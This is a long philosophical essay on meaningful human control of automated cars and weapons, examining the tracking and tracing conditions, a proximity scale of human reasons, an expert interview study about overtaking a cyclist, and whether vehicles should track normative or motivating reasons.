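In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the process that responds to reasons belongs to someone who can recognise them. Under the tracking condition, a machine only has to behave differently when the reasons of certain humans differ. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it needs no general capacity for moral understanding, and they compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which follows the temperature without understanding heat. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that a change in humidity alone should not move the mercury. Likewise, a machine that tracks a reason should ignore changes irrelevant to that reason.

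Requiring behaviour to vary with reasons, rather than requiring the agent to recognise them, is easiest to defend when a human is present. Behaviour under a powerful drug is defective because the person would have behaved the same way whatever reasons they had. A prosthetic hand that closes when its wearer has reason to grip something does not have this defect. The hand cannot recognise reasons, but its wearer can.

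When the relevant humans are absent, there may be nobody to recognise the reason. An engineer may have decided years earlier how a car should behave near cyclists, with certain situations in mind. If a cyclist is steering with one hand and holding a child's bicycle with the other, a human driver could see that this calls for extra room, even without having foreseen it. The car will give extra room only if its design happens to cover the case. Its behaviour can vary with the reasons its designers anticipated, but it lacks a person's open-ended receptivity to reasons nobody anticipated.

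One could still test such a car by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview. An interviewer would ask the relevant humans, rather than the car, what they would count as a reason in situations nobody had programmed for, and check whether the car behaved accordingly.

### The exact condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The requirement applies however many layers of software or equipment separate the human from the effects.

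The words "demonstrably and verifiably" require that the tracking can be checked, which neither source theory requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* classes Nozick's theory as externalist, meaning a belief can track the truth even if the believer cannot tell that it does. A machine whose behaviour varied in the right way would still fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition if nobody could check that it did.

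The condition requires a system to track both facts and reasons. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. To track the facts, the system should report children if and only if they are there. Now suppose the people at the target are young men carrying explosives instead. The commander may have a reason to attack that she did not have before, and to track her reasons, the system should change its behaviour to fit. A weapon could fail to track the facts by mistaking children for soldiers, or fail to track reasons by identifying the children correctly and attacking regardless.

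Whether a machine tracks the facts can depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine an aircraft fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than is in the tank. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, because they can correct the reading, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think has to be settled case by case. A machine may therefore be under meaningful human control even if it does not respond to its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks those of legislators or designers. People who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it, because they disagree about which norms the machine should follow.

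### Wolves, huskies and snow

A machine can give right answers by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) that was trained to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

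The classifier made mistakes in the experiment, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's retelling says that it sorts new pictures "unfailingly". The experimenters showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, of which eight were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the experimenters showed them which parts of each picture had most influenced the prediction, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

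The real result supports the philosophical point at least as well as the retelling does. The classifier scored eight out of ten because the researchers chose pictures in which eight of the animals stood in front of the background it associated with them. If they had swapped all the backgrounds, it would have scored close to zero. To track wolves, it would have to answer "wolf" for wolves and something else for huskies across a wide variety of backgrounds. The experiment also illustrates a second way of finding such a fault, which is to show people what influenced each prediction. The students had already seen two revealing mistakes, but fewer than half mentioned the snow before they were shown these influences.

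### Reliability and separate lanes

Nozick's conditions, read strictly, would exclude almost every machine that learns from data, because such machines make occasional mistakes even in ordinary situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore allow a system's behaviour to count as tracking for a particular purpose if its responses meet a threshold of reliability. They do not give a number for this threshold, which they expect to vary with the setting. In their view, a care robot in a hospital should respond more sensitively to a user's distress than a service robot in a shop.

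If tracking means responding well in enough of the situations that could arise, people can improve it by changing which situations can arise. Separate lanes, for example, can bring a car under control without any change to the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers test a car in 1,000 situations, 200 of which involve a cyclist. The car responds suitably in all 800 situations without a cyclist but in only 120 of those with one, or 92% overall. If road builders then give the car a lane that cyclists cannot enter, the 200 situations with a cyclist no longer arise, and the figure rises to 100%.

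The improvement is real only if the lane keeps cyclists out. A warning in the owner's manual not to use the car near cyclists leaves those encounters as likely as before, so they still belong in the test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest specifying a "moral operational design domain", which would cover where a system ought to operate as well as where it technically can. They also require the system to stay within it.

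### The tracing condition and where the two conditions part

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them answerable for those effects. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a supervisor of an automated vehicle who does not know the traffic rules and so lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

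Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which tracing fails even though nobody intends any harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well, but they do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders know that these decisions are theirs, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap.

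This case leaves open how the weapon actually behaves. If it attacked only when the commanders had good reason to attack, in every situation it could plausibly face, the tracking condition would be met but the tracing condition would still fail.

Tracing can also hold without tracking. Suppose a commander wants to hit only soldiers and knows that her weapon cannot distinguish them from civilians, but launches it anyway because she is short of time. She understands the weapon and knows that people will blame her, but its behaviour does not vary with her reason to spare civilians. Like the person who tosses a coin, she seems responsible for taking the risk, although she does not control whom the weapon hits.

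The commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example also uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but she does so deliberately, to gain a military advantage through an unlawful attack. They argue that this attack satisfies both conditions, because she knows what the weapon will do, and it responds to her reasons and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to. She is therefore fully culpable, and there is no gap.

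This verdict is right about her guilt but harder to reconcile with the wording of the tracking condition. If the "relevant" moral reasons include the laws of war, the weapon does not track them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to count the commander's wrong reasons as the relevant ones here. Yet they say a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws and perhaps ignore its driver's personal reading of them. It is disputed whether tracking concerns good reasons or merely the reasons people actually have.

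They take the case to show why tracking is not sufficient for good behaviour. A machine that faithfully follows a bad person's reasons will do bad things, and meaningful human control does not prevent this. They still regard such control as necessary for a machine to be morally good, but they accept that a machine can achieve worthy goals without tracking. They therefore more plausibly mean that people cannot depend on a machine without such control to keep doing good, just as people could not depend on the wolf classifier to stay right when the background changed.

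### A restatement in notation

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state their condition in words only. The following restatement is not theirs, but it makes the parts of the condition easier to separate. Let *x* stand for the facts of a situation and *r* for the relevant human reasons. Let π(*x*, *r*) be what the machine does in that situation, and let *A*(*x*, *r*) be the set of behaviours that the reasons support there. In the actual situation, with facts *x*₀ and reasons *r*₀, the machine satisfies the reasons if

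$$\pi(x_0, r_0) \in A(x_0, r_0)$$

This is a fact about one occasion. Tracking concerns a variation set *W* of altered situations, and it requires the machine's behaviour to fall within the supported set in a large enough share of them:

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{(x,r)\in W} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(x,r)\in A(x,r)\big] \;\geq\; \tau$$

Here |*W*| is the number of situations in the set. The term in bold equals 1 when the behaviour is among those supported and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of situations in which the machine behaves suitably. The threshold τ is the required reliability. The function π must stay the same throughout, which corresponds to holding the method or mechanism fixed.

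Nozick's treatment of action already contains the reason for using a set of supported behaviours rather than a single correct one. A person who gives to one of two permissible charities is no less sensitive to what is right if they would have given to the other in a nearby situation. As *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* explains, Nozick therefore required that the person would not do the act if it were not permitted, and would do it if it were mandatory. Both conditions follow from requiring π to lie in *A*, because the machine then never performs an act outside *A* and always performs an act that is the only member of *A*.

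A machine that always behaves the same way will satisfy the formula if the reasons support that behaviour in nearly every situation in *W*. For example, a car that never overtakes would score 96% on a set in which following is suitable in 96 situations out of 100. The variation set therefore has to include enough situations that require different behaviour, and the threshold should be higher than any fixed behaviour could reach. The formula also counts every failure equally, although hitting a cyclist is much worse than delaying a driver. A weighted average would fix this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

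Writing *r* as an input to π also hides a practical problem, because a car has no sensor for reasons. A driver's hurry can affect the car only if it leaves some trace, such as a setting or a spoken request. A legislator's reasons reach the car through road signs, maps and software. If a reason changes without leaving a trace, the car cannot respond to the change.

### Two cars behind a cyclist

Two imaginary cars in the Tesla's position illustrate the difference between satisfying reasons once and varying with them. The first stays a fixed distance behind whatever is in front of it. The second overtakes a slow cyclist when the law allows it and the opposite lane is clear. Otherwise it follows, and drops back if the cyclist seems uneasy. In the actual situation, the double line forbids overtaking, so we can assume for now that the reasons support following.

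| Situation | Supported behaviour | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: solid lines, opposite lane empty | follow | follows: fits | follows: fits |
| Variant 1: broken line, opposite lane empty | overtake | follows: does not fit | overtakes: fits |
| Variant 2: broken line, lorry approaching | follow | follows: fits | follows: fits |
| Variant 3: solid lines, opposite lane empty, but the law now lets cars cross them to pass slow cyclists | overtake | follows: does not fit | overtakes: fits |
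| Variant 4: solid lines, steady oncoming traffic, cyclist keeps glancing back nervously | drop back | follows at the same distance: does not fit | drops back: fits |

The two cars behave alike in the actual situation. Across the four variants, the first car's behaviour fits in one and the second car's fits in all four, so any threshold above one quarter separates them. Variant 2 does not help to separate them, and if the variation set contained only situations with approaching lorries, both cars would score 100%.

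Variants 1 and 2 change the visible facts of the road, but variant 3 changes only the lawmaker's reasons. The road looks the same, so the second car can respond only if someone has sent it the new rule. If its maker does this by rewriting the software, the car alone has not responded, because the old software would have kept following. But the car and its maker together have responded, and on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, the people involved are part of the system that has to track reasons.

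The entries under "supported behaviour" are assumptions. Several experts who watched the Tesla scene thought that the car should overtake despite the solid lines. If they are right, both cars behave wrongly in the actual situation, although the second still behaves suitably in all four variants. A car can therefore track reasons well in general and still fail on a particular occasion. The first car can also behave suitably on one occasion even though it tracks only the presence of an object ahead.

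## Levels of reasons, from steering to social norms

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left the relevant human reasons to be determined case by case. An engineer applying the tracking condition needs a way to sort those reasons and relate them to what a car does. To provide one, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, combined a model of driving from traffic psychology with ideas from the philosophy of action. They also treat tracking as a matter of degree, so one design can track human reasons better than another.

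### Michon's three levels of driving

In 1985, John Michon divided driving into three levels. Strategic planning covers the trip, including its destination and route. Tactical manoeuvring covers interactions with surrounding traffic, such as overtaking. Operational control consists of steering, braking and accelerating. Each level constrains the one below it. For example, a driver who has decided to leave at the next exit has to change lanes, which requires turning the wheel.

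Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derive a notion of control from this model, in which an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They think this notion is too weak, because a passenger who had only typed in a destination would count as controlling the car, even with no idea how it gets there. Software could also count as a controller, although only a human can be held responsible for a crash.

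Tracking counts only human reasons and doesn't require anyone to operate the vehicle, so a car with nobody at the wheel could be under meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) contrasts control theories in engineering, which concern an operator's causal influence on a machine, with tracking, which concerns whether the machine's behaviour fits people's reasons and varies with them.

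### The proximity scale

The philosophy of action offers a wider range of reasons than Michon's model. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight without yet having done anything about it. She thought people cite intentions mainly to make sense of behaviour, not to identify its physical causes. Michael Bratman later explained how plans organise what people do. Someone who plans to be home by six, for example, will tend to reject a long detour without reconsidering the plan. Alfred Mele called intentions for the present moment proximal and intentions for later distal. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, because they coordinate behaviour much as plans do.

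Several such reasons can explain the same act. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave so she can get home, and she wants to get home so she can sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch or compress the explanation.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale orders human reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The scale is continuous, and only the relative position of reasons matters, but dividing it into classes is convenient. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, names four classes. The table applies these to the car behind the cyclist.

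| Level | Example of a reason | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral (norms and values) | to prevent head-on collisions on this stretch of road | a legislator |
| Strategic | to reach the office in time for a meeting | a passenger |
| Tactical | to pass the cyclist | a supervising driver |
| Operational | to brake now | the same driver, when a lorry appears |

A person can have a distal reason without any proximal ones. Train passengers, for example, want to arrive on time but usually have no view about when the train should brake. An automated car can likewise track a passenger's reasons without detailed instructions. Its design partly determines whose reasons it tracks best. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a system may respond more to the distal reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation or to the driver's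 proximal ones.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a proximal or distal reason can be a good reason or merely one that motivates somebody, so a reason's place on the scale doesn't show which kind it is.

### A car with two modes

A dual-mode car can be driven by hand or by its own system. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss the Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016, a level 2 car whose driver had to supervise at all times. Such a car tracks proximal reasons well. It slows when the driver brakes, drives itself when the driver switches on automated mode, and returns control when the driver touches the wheel or pedals. If the driver had braked in time, the car would have stopped.

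But he also wanted to reach his destination safely, and the car did not track this more distal reason. It failed to detect the lorry and to act on signs that he was no longer supervising. He had not touched the controls for a long time and had not reacted to several warnings, yet the car continued when it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. On Michon's model, he arguably kept strategic control until the crash, because the car was still taking him where he wanted to go.

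A better camera might have prevented this crash, but the car would still have had no way to respond to an inattentive driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. A car that pulls over by itself serves the driver's plan to arrive alive better than one that waits for him to brake. The argument is convincing here because almost every driver has that plan. When a plan is less widely shared, a car that overrides the driver's immediate commands may be acting on a plan he doesn't have.

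To show how a designer could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a simple algorithm with two rules:

1. Rule out any reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, follow the most proximal.

Two stories illustrate this ordering of reasons. Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog and cannot see a wrecked car in her lane. Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so her car steers around the wreck. John reaches the same place in automated mode. He knows he ought to stop and help but wants to go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan.

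Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this policy for all cars. They say it favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that a different algorithm could give users more control. They also consider the objection that no car understands reasons well enough to notice such conflicts. They reply that the whole system, including its designers and users, has to respond, so people can build the right response into the car in advance. This would work for a rule such as stopping at a wreck, but only where someone has foreseen the conflict.

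### What the scale orders

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that a reason's proximity to behaviour depends on time and complexity. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more general, and they can often be broken down into proximal ones. For example, a plan to drive home can be broken down into turns and changes of speed. They add that complex reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones, which suggests a third measure, the number of causal steps between a reason and the behaviour. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also mention distance in space.

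Ranking reasons by time can give a different order from ranking them by generality. Suppose a passenger changes her destination during the trip, and an engineer decided four years ago how hard the car should brake. The passenger's reason is more recent but also more general, so it is more proximal by time but more distal by generality. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss the related case of a vehicle on Mars that responds to an operator on Earth after about 14 minutes. They argue that the delay doesn't matter because it leaves the order of the reasons unchanged. This holds if the delay affects every reason equally, but the engineer's reason and the passenger's have different delays.

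Causal distance can also conflict with generality. John's duty to help is more general than his plan to go home, but the software applies the duty directly, rather than through his plan, and overrides him. Similarly, a traffic law written into a planner's cost function may be fewer causal steps from the steering than a driver's wish to overtake, which might affect the car only if the driver takes over.

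These conflicts matter mainly because the algorithm uses the order to decide which reason takes priority. Generality seems the best basis for the order, since it gives the intended results for Lucy and John, but a more general reason isn't always more important. For example, a driver might brake because a child runs into the road, even though braking will make the driver late for work. Braking conflicts with the driver's more distal plan to arrive on time, so under a literal reading of rule 1, the car should ignore the brake pedal.

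One could repair the rule by starting with the most distal reason and keeping each subsequent reason only if it is compatible with those already kept. The car would keep the norm of protecting life, drop the plan to arrive on time because it now conflicts with that norm, and then keep the driver's reason to brake.

Even under the repaired rule, it is unclear what the car should do behind the cyclist. If the ban on crossing the double line counts as the most distal reason, the car has to stay behind. But the legislator's purpose, to keep people safe, is more general than the ban, and it might support crossing the line if following closely endangers the cyclist and the opposite lane is empty. The answer then depends on whether the designer lists the law and its purpose as separate reasons. The scale also can't rank reasons that are equally distal, and this may be true of the cyclist's wish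 for more room and the driver's wish to pass.

### Eighteen experts on everyday driving

In their interview study, Suryana and colleagues showed experts a video of an automated vehicle behind a slow cyclist, and used the four levels to classify what the experts thought an automated vehicle should take into account. They invited 35 people, found through their own networks and referrals, and 18 took part, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They report that the participants came from seven countries but list only four: seven people worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. The researchers had sent invitations to seven countries.

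Before showing the video, the interviewer asked what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect its plan. The researchers divided the answers into statements. For each one, they noted the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, whose reason it was and its level. When an expert did not state a reason, the researchers sometimes inferred one from the rest of the answer.

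The researchers assigned the levels independently and then compared their results using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They report a kappa of 0.77 for the moral level and 0.62 for the tactical level, each for one pair of coders. Agreement was much lower for the strategic level (0.11 to 0.22) and the operational level (0.00 to 0.18). The researchers then discussed their differences until they agreed on every statement.

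Kappa can be misleadingly low for a rare category, which may partly explain the operational figure. But strategic reasons are about as common as moral ones in the final classification, so researchers who knew the scale well often disagreed about whether a reason was strategic. If a car's software prioritised reasons by level, its behaviour could depend on who had classified them.

The analysis produced 13 categories of reasons. The table shows which levels of behaviour the experts' remarks applied to, with an example of what they wanted from a vehicle.

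| Category | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | moral, tactical, operational | obey traffic signals |
| Social appropriateness | moral, tactical | avoid movements that seem threatening |
| Environmental impact | moral, strategic | keep traffic flowing to reduce emissions |
| Fairness | moral, strategic, tactical | protect people equally, whatever their wealth |
| Efficiency | strategic, tactical | avoid needless hesitation |
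| Acceptance | strategic, tactical | drive in a way that passengers find acceptable |
| Cultural adaptation | moral, strategic, tactical | give way as local people expect |
| Safety | all four | leave extra room when something blocks the view |
| Interaction management | moral, strategic, tactical | slow down to show pedestrians that they can cross |
| Comfort | strategic, tactical | avoid harsh braking |
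| Continuous control | operational | keep monitoring the road in routine driving |
| Control transition | operational | warn drivers in good time before they must take over |
| Vigilance and readiness | operational | do not rely on drivers to stay alert |

No new category appeared after the 14th interview, which suggests that a few more interviews with similar experts would have added little. However, five of the categories came from a single expert each: environmental impact, acceptance, continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness. The list is better evidence of the variety of reasons than of how widely experts share them.

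Some reasons also vary by place. One expert said that Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, whereas people in California might consider this wrong. The interview study is part of Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which concludes that human reasons depend on context and do not behave like fixed values or isolated cost terms. A planner that adds up a few penalties with constant weights would therefore represent them poorly.

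### Ranking the people behind the cyclist scene

Experts who expected an overtake gave a wider range of reasons than those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the law. One British expert expected the car to overtake because, they said, UK drivers may pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

The researchers then asked the experts to rank the intentions of three people: a passenger who wants to reach the office on time, a cyclist who wants a safe distance, and a policymaker who wants everyone to stay in their lane for safety. One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. The other 17 answered as follows.

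| Person | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

This ranking gives less support to overtaking than the experts' comments did. The car could give the cyclist enough room either by dropping back or by passing widely in the opposite lane, so the choice depends on how the policymaker and the passenger are ranked. Nobody ranked the passenger first, so the ten experts who put the policymaker first or second all ranked the policymaker above the passenger, and their rankings support following the cyclist.

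The descriptions may also have influenced the result, because the cyclist wanted safety and the passenger only punctuality. A passenger on the way to hospital might have ranked higher. The experts also said in the questionnaire whether they preferred staying behind, passing within the lane or crossing into the opposite lane. Those answers would be more direct evidence, but the article does not report them.

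### When a vehicle may depart from the law

From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derive three principles for situations like this one:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes before the interests of better-protected people, such as the car's passengers.
2. Obeying the law is the default. A limited departure may be justified if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable users or harm collective interests, for instance by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks, provided that the departure fully maintains safety.
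3. A departure must serve the public good and not just the convenience of the people in the car.

Under these principles, the cyclist's discomfort might justify crossing the double line, but the passenger's meeting cannot. In an earlier preprint, Suryana and colleagues allowed "pragmatic actions" when strict obedience got in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as the vehicle remained safe. The passenger's delay could have counted as a loss of efficiency, so overtaking for the passenger's sake is harder to justify under the published version.

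The requirement to maintain safety fully is hard to apply because every overtake carries some risk. One expert in the study said that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. A usable principle would have to set an acceptable level of added risk, or compare the risk of overtaking with that of continuing to follow. It would also have to set the level of discomfort that justifies breaking the law.

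Suryana and colleagues think the experts' reasoning resembles Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm, in which distal reasons can override proximal ones. But the algorithm lets a legal norm override any conflicting reason that is more proximal, whereas many of the experts would set traffic law aside if doing so served road users better. The experts' priorities depend on who is vulnerable and what is at stake, and a designer cannot infer either from a reason's distance from the behaviour.

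### What expert opinion can show

The interviews can reveal reasons that a designer might overlook, such as how a car following closely affects a cyclist. They also show that well-informed people disagree, and sometimes why. But they cannot establish which reasons a vehicle *should* track. Even if most experts favour crossing the line, the legal expert who opposed it may have had the better argument. Santoni de Sio and colleagues regard the choice of relevant people and reasons as a normative decision for society that nobody can standardise once and for all.

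Experts on automated vehicles also have limited authority to speak for the people whose reasons are being considered. They may know how cyclists tend to react, but the study did not interview anyone specifically as a cyclist, a passenger or a legislator. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the answers mainly reflect Western views, and only one participant specialised in law. A larger and more varied group would better show what people think, though a majority could still undervalue the interests of a small group of road users.

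The experts' assumptions may be more useful than their votes for building a test of tracking. Their answers changed with the local law, the traffic in the opposite lane and whether a driver could take over. Each of these belongs in a variation set, because at least one expert thought it should affect what the vehicle does behind the cyclist.

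## Whether a vehicle should track normative or motivating reasons

The word "reason" can mean what moves a person to act, which philosophers call a motivating reason, or a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, which they call a normative reason. A driver may have a motivating reason to turn left even when there is no normative reason to do so. In 2022, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that the tracking condition does not specify which kind a machine should respond to. He argued that it should respond to normative reasons, and that this makes it harder to use tracking to find out who is responsible.

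### An impatient owner

In Donald Davidson's influential account, a motivating reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts about the world. A person's motivating and normative reasons match when her beliefs are true and she cares about what matters, but a false belief or misplaced concern can make them differ.

Suppose the owner of an automated car is stuck behind a cyclist and tells the car to squeeze past with 50 centimetres to spare. She may be making a factual mistake, believing this won't bother the cyclist, or a moral one, knowing it will frighten the cyclist but thinking this doesn't count against it. In both cases she has a motivating reason to pass closely. Saving half a minute does count in favour of doing so, but the danger to the cyclist counts much more strongly against it. A car that tracked her motivating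 reasons would squeeze past, while one that tracked the normative reasons would wait until it could leave more room.

Another owner might want his car to give cyclists two metres, but only to protect its paint. If the car tracked his motives, it would leave that gap as long as he worried about scratches. If he bought a scratch-proof coating, it would start passing closely, although cyclists would still need just as much room.

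Much of the work on tracking describes reasons in motivational terms. In a 2018 study of lorries driving in convoy, Simeon Calvert and colleagues used "reasons" to mean any factors that can motivate and explain behaviour, including intentions and plans. According to *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving*, if a driver has a reason to change lanes smoothly, the system should change lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking both as recognising and executing human moral intentions and as requiring the design to reflect the relevant principles and values. These two descriptions conflict when someone's intentions are bad.

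In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Atay Kozlovski defends the loose usage. He thinks "reasons" can stand for goals, plans, norms and values, so designers can include whatever matters in a particular setting. This is convenient when a user's goals and the relevant norms agree. When they conflict, as they do for the impatient owner, the designer still has to decide which the car should follow.

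The founding paper supports both the normative and the motivating reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness to *moral* reasons and say that selecting the relevant ones means selecting norms and values. But when a commander orders an unlawful attack for the wrong reasons, they still count those reasons as ones her weapon tracks.

### The argument for normative reasons

Veluwenkamp's first argument runs as follows:

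1. Tracking matters for responsibility because it applies to machines the responsiveness to reasons that theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's require of people.
2. If so, tracking must concern the same kind of reasons as those theories.
3. Those theories concern normative reasons.
4. Therefore, tracking must concern normative reasons.

He supports the third premise with the example of a drug addict. She wants the high and believes the drug will produce it, so she acts on a motivating reason. A hypnotised person also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to one's own motives were enough for control, both would have it. But the addict lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop, such as a better life and more friends.

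The third premise seems right, although Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer asks what the *person* would count as a reason. Her answers must form an understandable pattern that includes moral reasons, and the theory considers situations in which she has sufficient reason to act differently, whether or not she wants to.

However, these theories require only a capacity to respond to normative reasons. If the impatient owner herself drives past the cyclist, knowing that she should not, she is responsible because she was able to act on that knowledge. A car has to meet a threshold of reliability, and one that responded reliably to normative reasons would seldom do wrong. The normative reading therefore sets a higher standard for a car than a person must meet to be responsible. It also conflicts with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's claim that a machine can be under meaningful human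 control while pursuing bad goals.

The second premise is true of the whole process that leads to an action, but not necessarily of each part. An ordinary car responds only to its driver's motives, since it turns when she turns the wheel, whether or not she has a good reason to. She is still responsible for where it goes, because she and the car together can respond to normative reasons. Similarly, an automated car could carry out a person's decisions while the person did the moral thinking.

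This division of labour fails when no one is deliberating while the car drives, for example when it acts on preferences its owner entered last year. The argument for tracking normative reasons is therefore stronger for a driverless taxi than for a car with an attentive supervisor.

Someone could reject the first premise because they value tracking for another purpose. A manufacturer, for example, might want cars that do what customers ask. That is a legitimate aim, but achieving it would not show that anyone has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

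A more general objection comes from philosophers who think that all normative reasons depend on a person's motivations. Many of them mean the motivations she would have in ideal conditions, for example if she were well informed and reasoned well. On this view too, a car that followed its owner's actual intentions would often fail to track normative reasons.

### The case for motivating reasons

A car that tracked only normative reasons might interfere too much. Kozlovski compares two requests. In one, a user wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, and it seems sensible for the car to refuse. In the other, a gambling addict asks to go to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse to take him.

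A defender of the normative reading can reply that a person's choice is itself a normative reason to respect it. The car would then follow the gambler's instructions because there is a good reason to let people decide where they go. This reason would not extend to the flower bed case.

It is difficult to say where the limit lies. Harm to other people does not separate the two cases, because the gambling also harms the child, who loses the college fund. The difference may be that the car itself would crush the flowers, whereas the gambler would gamble after a lawful journey. The moral operational design domain proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offers a practical solution. Kozlovski illustrates it with a car that may not drive onto lawns except in emergencies and does not evaluate its passengers' destinations. The people who set these rules would still need normative reasons for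 them.

A person's wishes also matter when normative reasons leave several options open. Kozlovski borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet they may not be exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and often it would not. Ruth Chang argues that in such cases people can create a reason for one option by committing to it. A passenger who chooses a coastal road over a quicker motorway might be doing this on a small scale. The car can't determine the right route from the roads alone, so it needs information about what the passenger wants.

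Motivating reasons are also easier to observe than normative ones. People report their motives in interviews and reveal them through the settings they choose and when they take over the wheel, but no instrument can detect that something really counts in favour of an action. This matters because the tracking condition requires responsiveness that people can verify. Motivating reasons are less controversial too, since even philosophers who deny that normative reasons exist usually accept that people have motives.

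If normative reasons are facts, a car can measure many of them, such as the width of the gap or the speed of an approaching lorry. It cannot measure how much each fact should count, and observing drivers' motives doesn't provide this either. In Kozlovski's account, a person either acted for a given reason or did not, whereas normative reasons vary in strength and people have to weigh them against each other. A complete record of why drivers overtook a cyclist would not show whether they had given the cyclist's safety enough weight.

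### Reasons that belong to everyone

Veluwenkamp's second argument depends on a distinction introduced by Thomas Nagel. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it refers back to the person who has it. A man may have a reason to visit a woman in hospital because she is *his* mother, a reason a stranger does not share. A reason is agent-neutral if its statement contains no such reference. If the man should visit because this would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could produce as much by visiting someone has an equally strong reason to do so.

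Classical utilitarianism holds that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, which makes all moral reasons agent-neutral. Many other consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, also think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Some of their opponents think each person has a reason not to steal even if stealing would prevent several thefts by others. This reason is agent-relative because it concerns the person's own conduct, not the total number of thefts.

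The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An account of meaningful human control should show who is responsible when a machine causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in showing this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking them cannot play that part.
4. Therefore, the account is incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

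Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by imagining a rule under which a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always minimises casualties. The aim is admirable, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, we could not use the rule to identify anyone as responsible. He wants an account of control to ensure both that the right people are responsible and that others can find out who they are.

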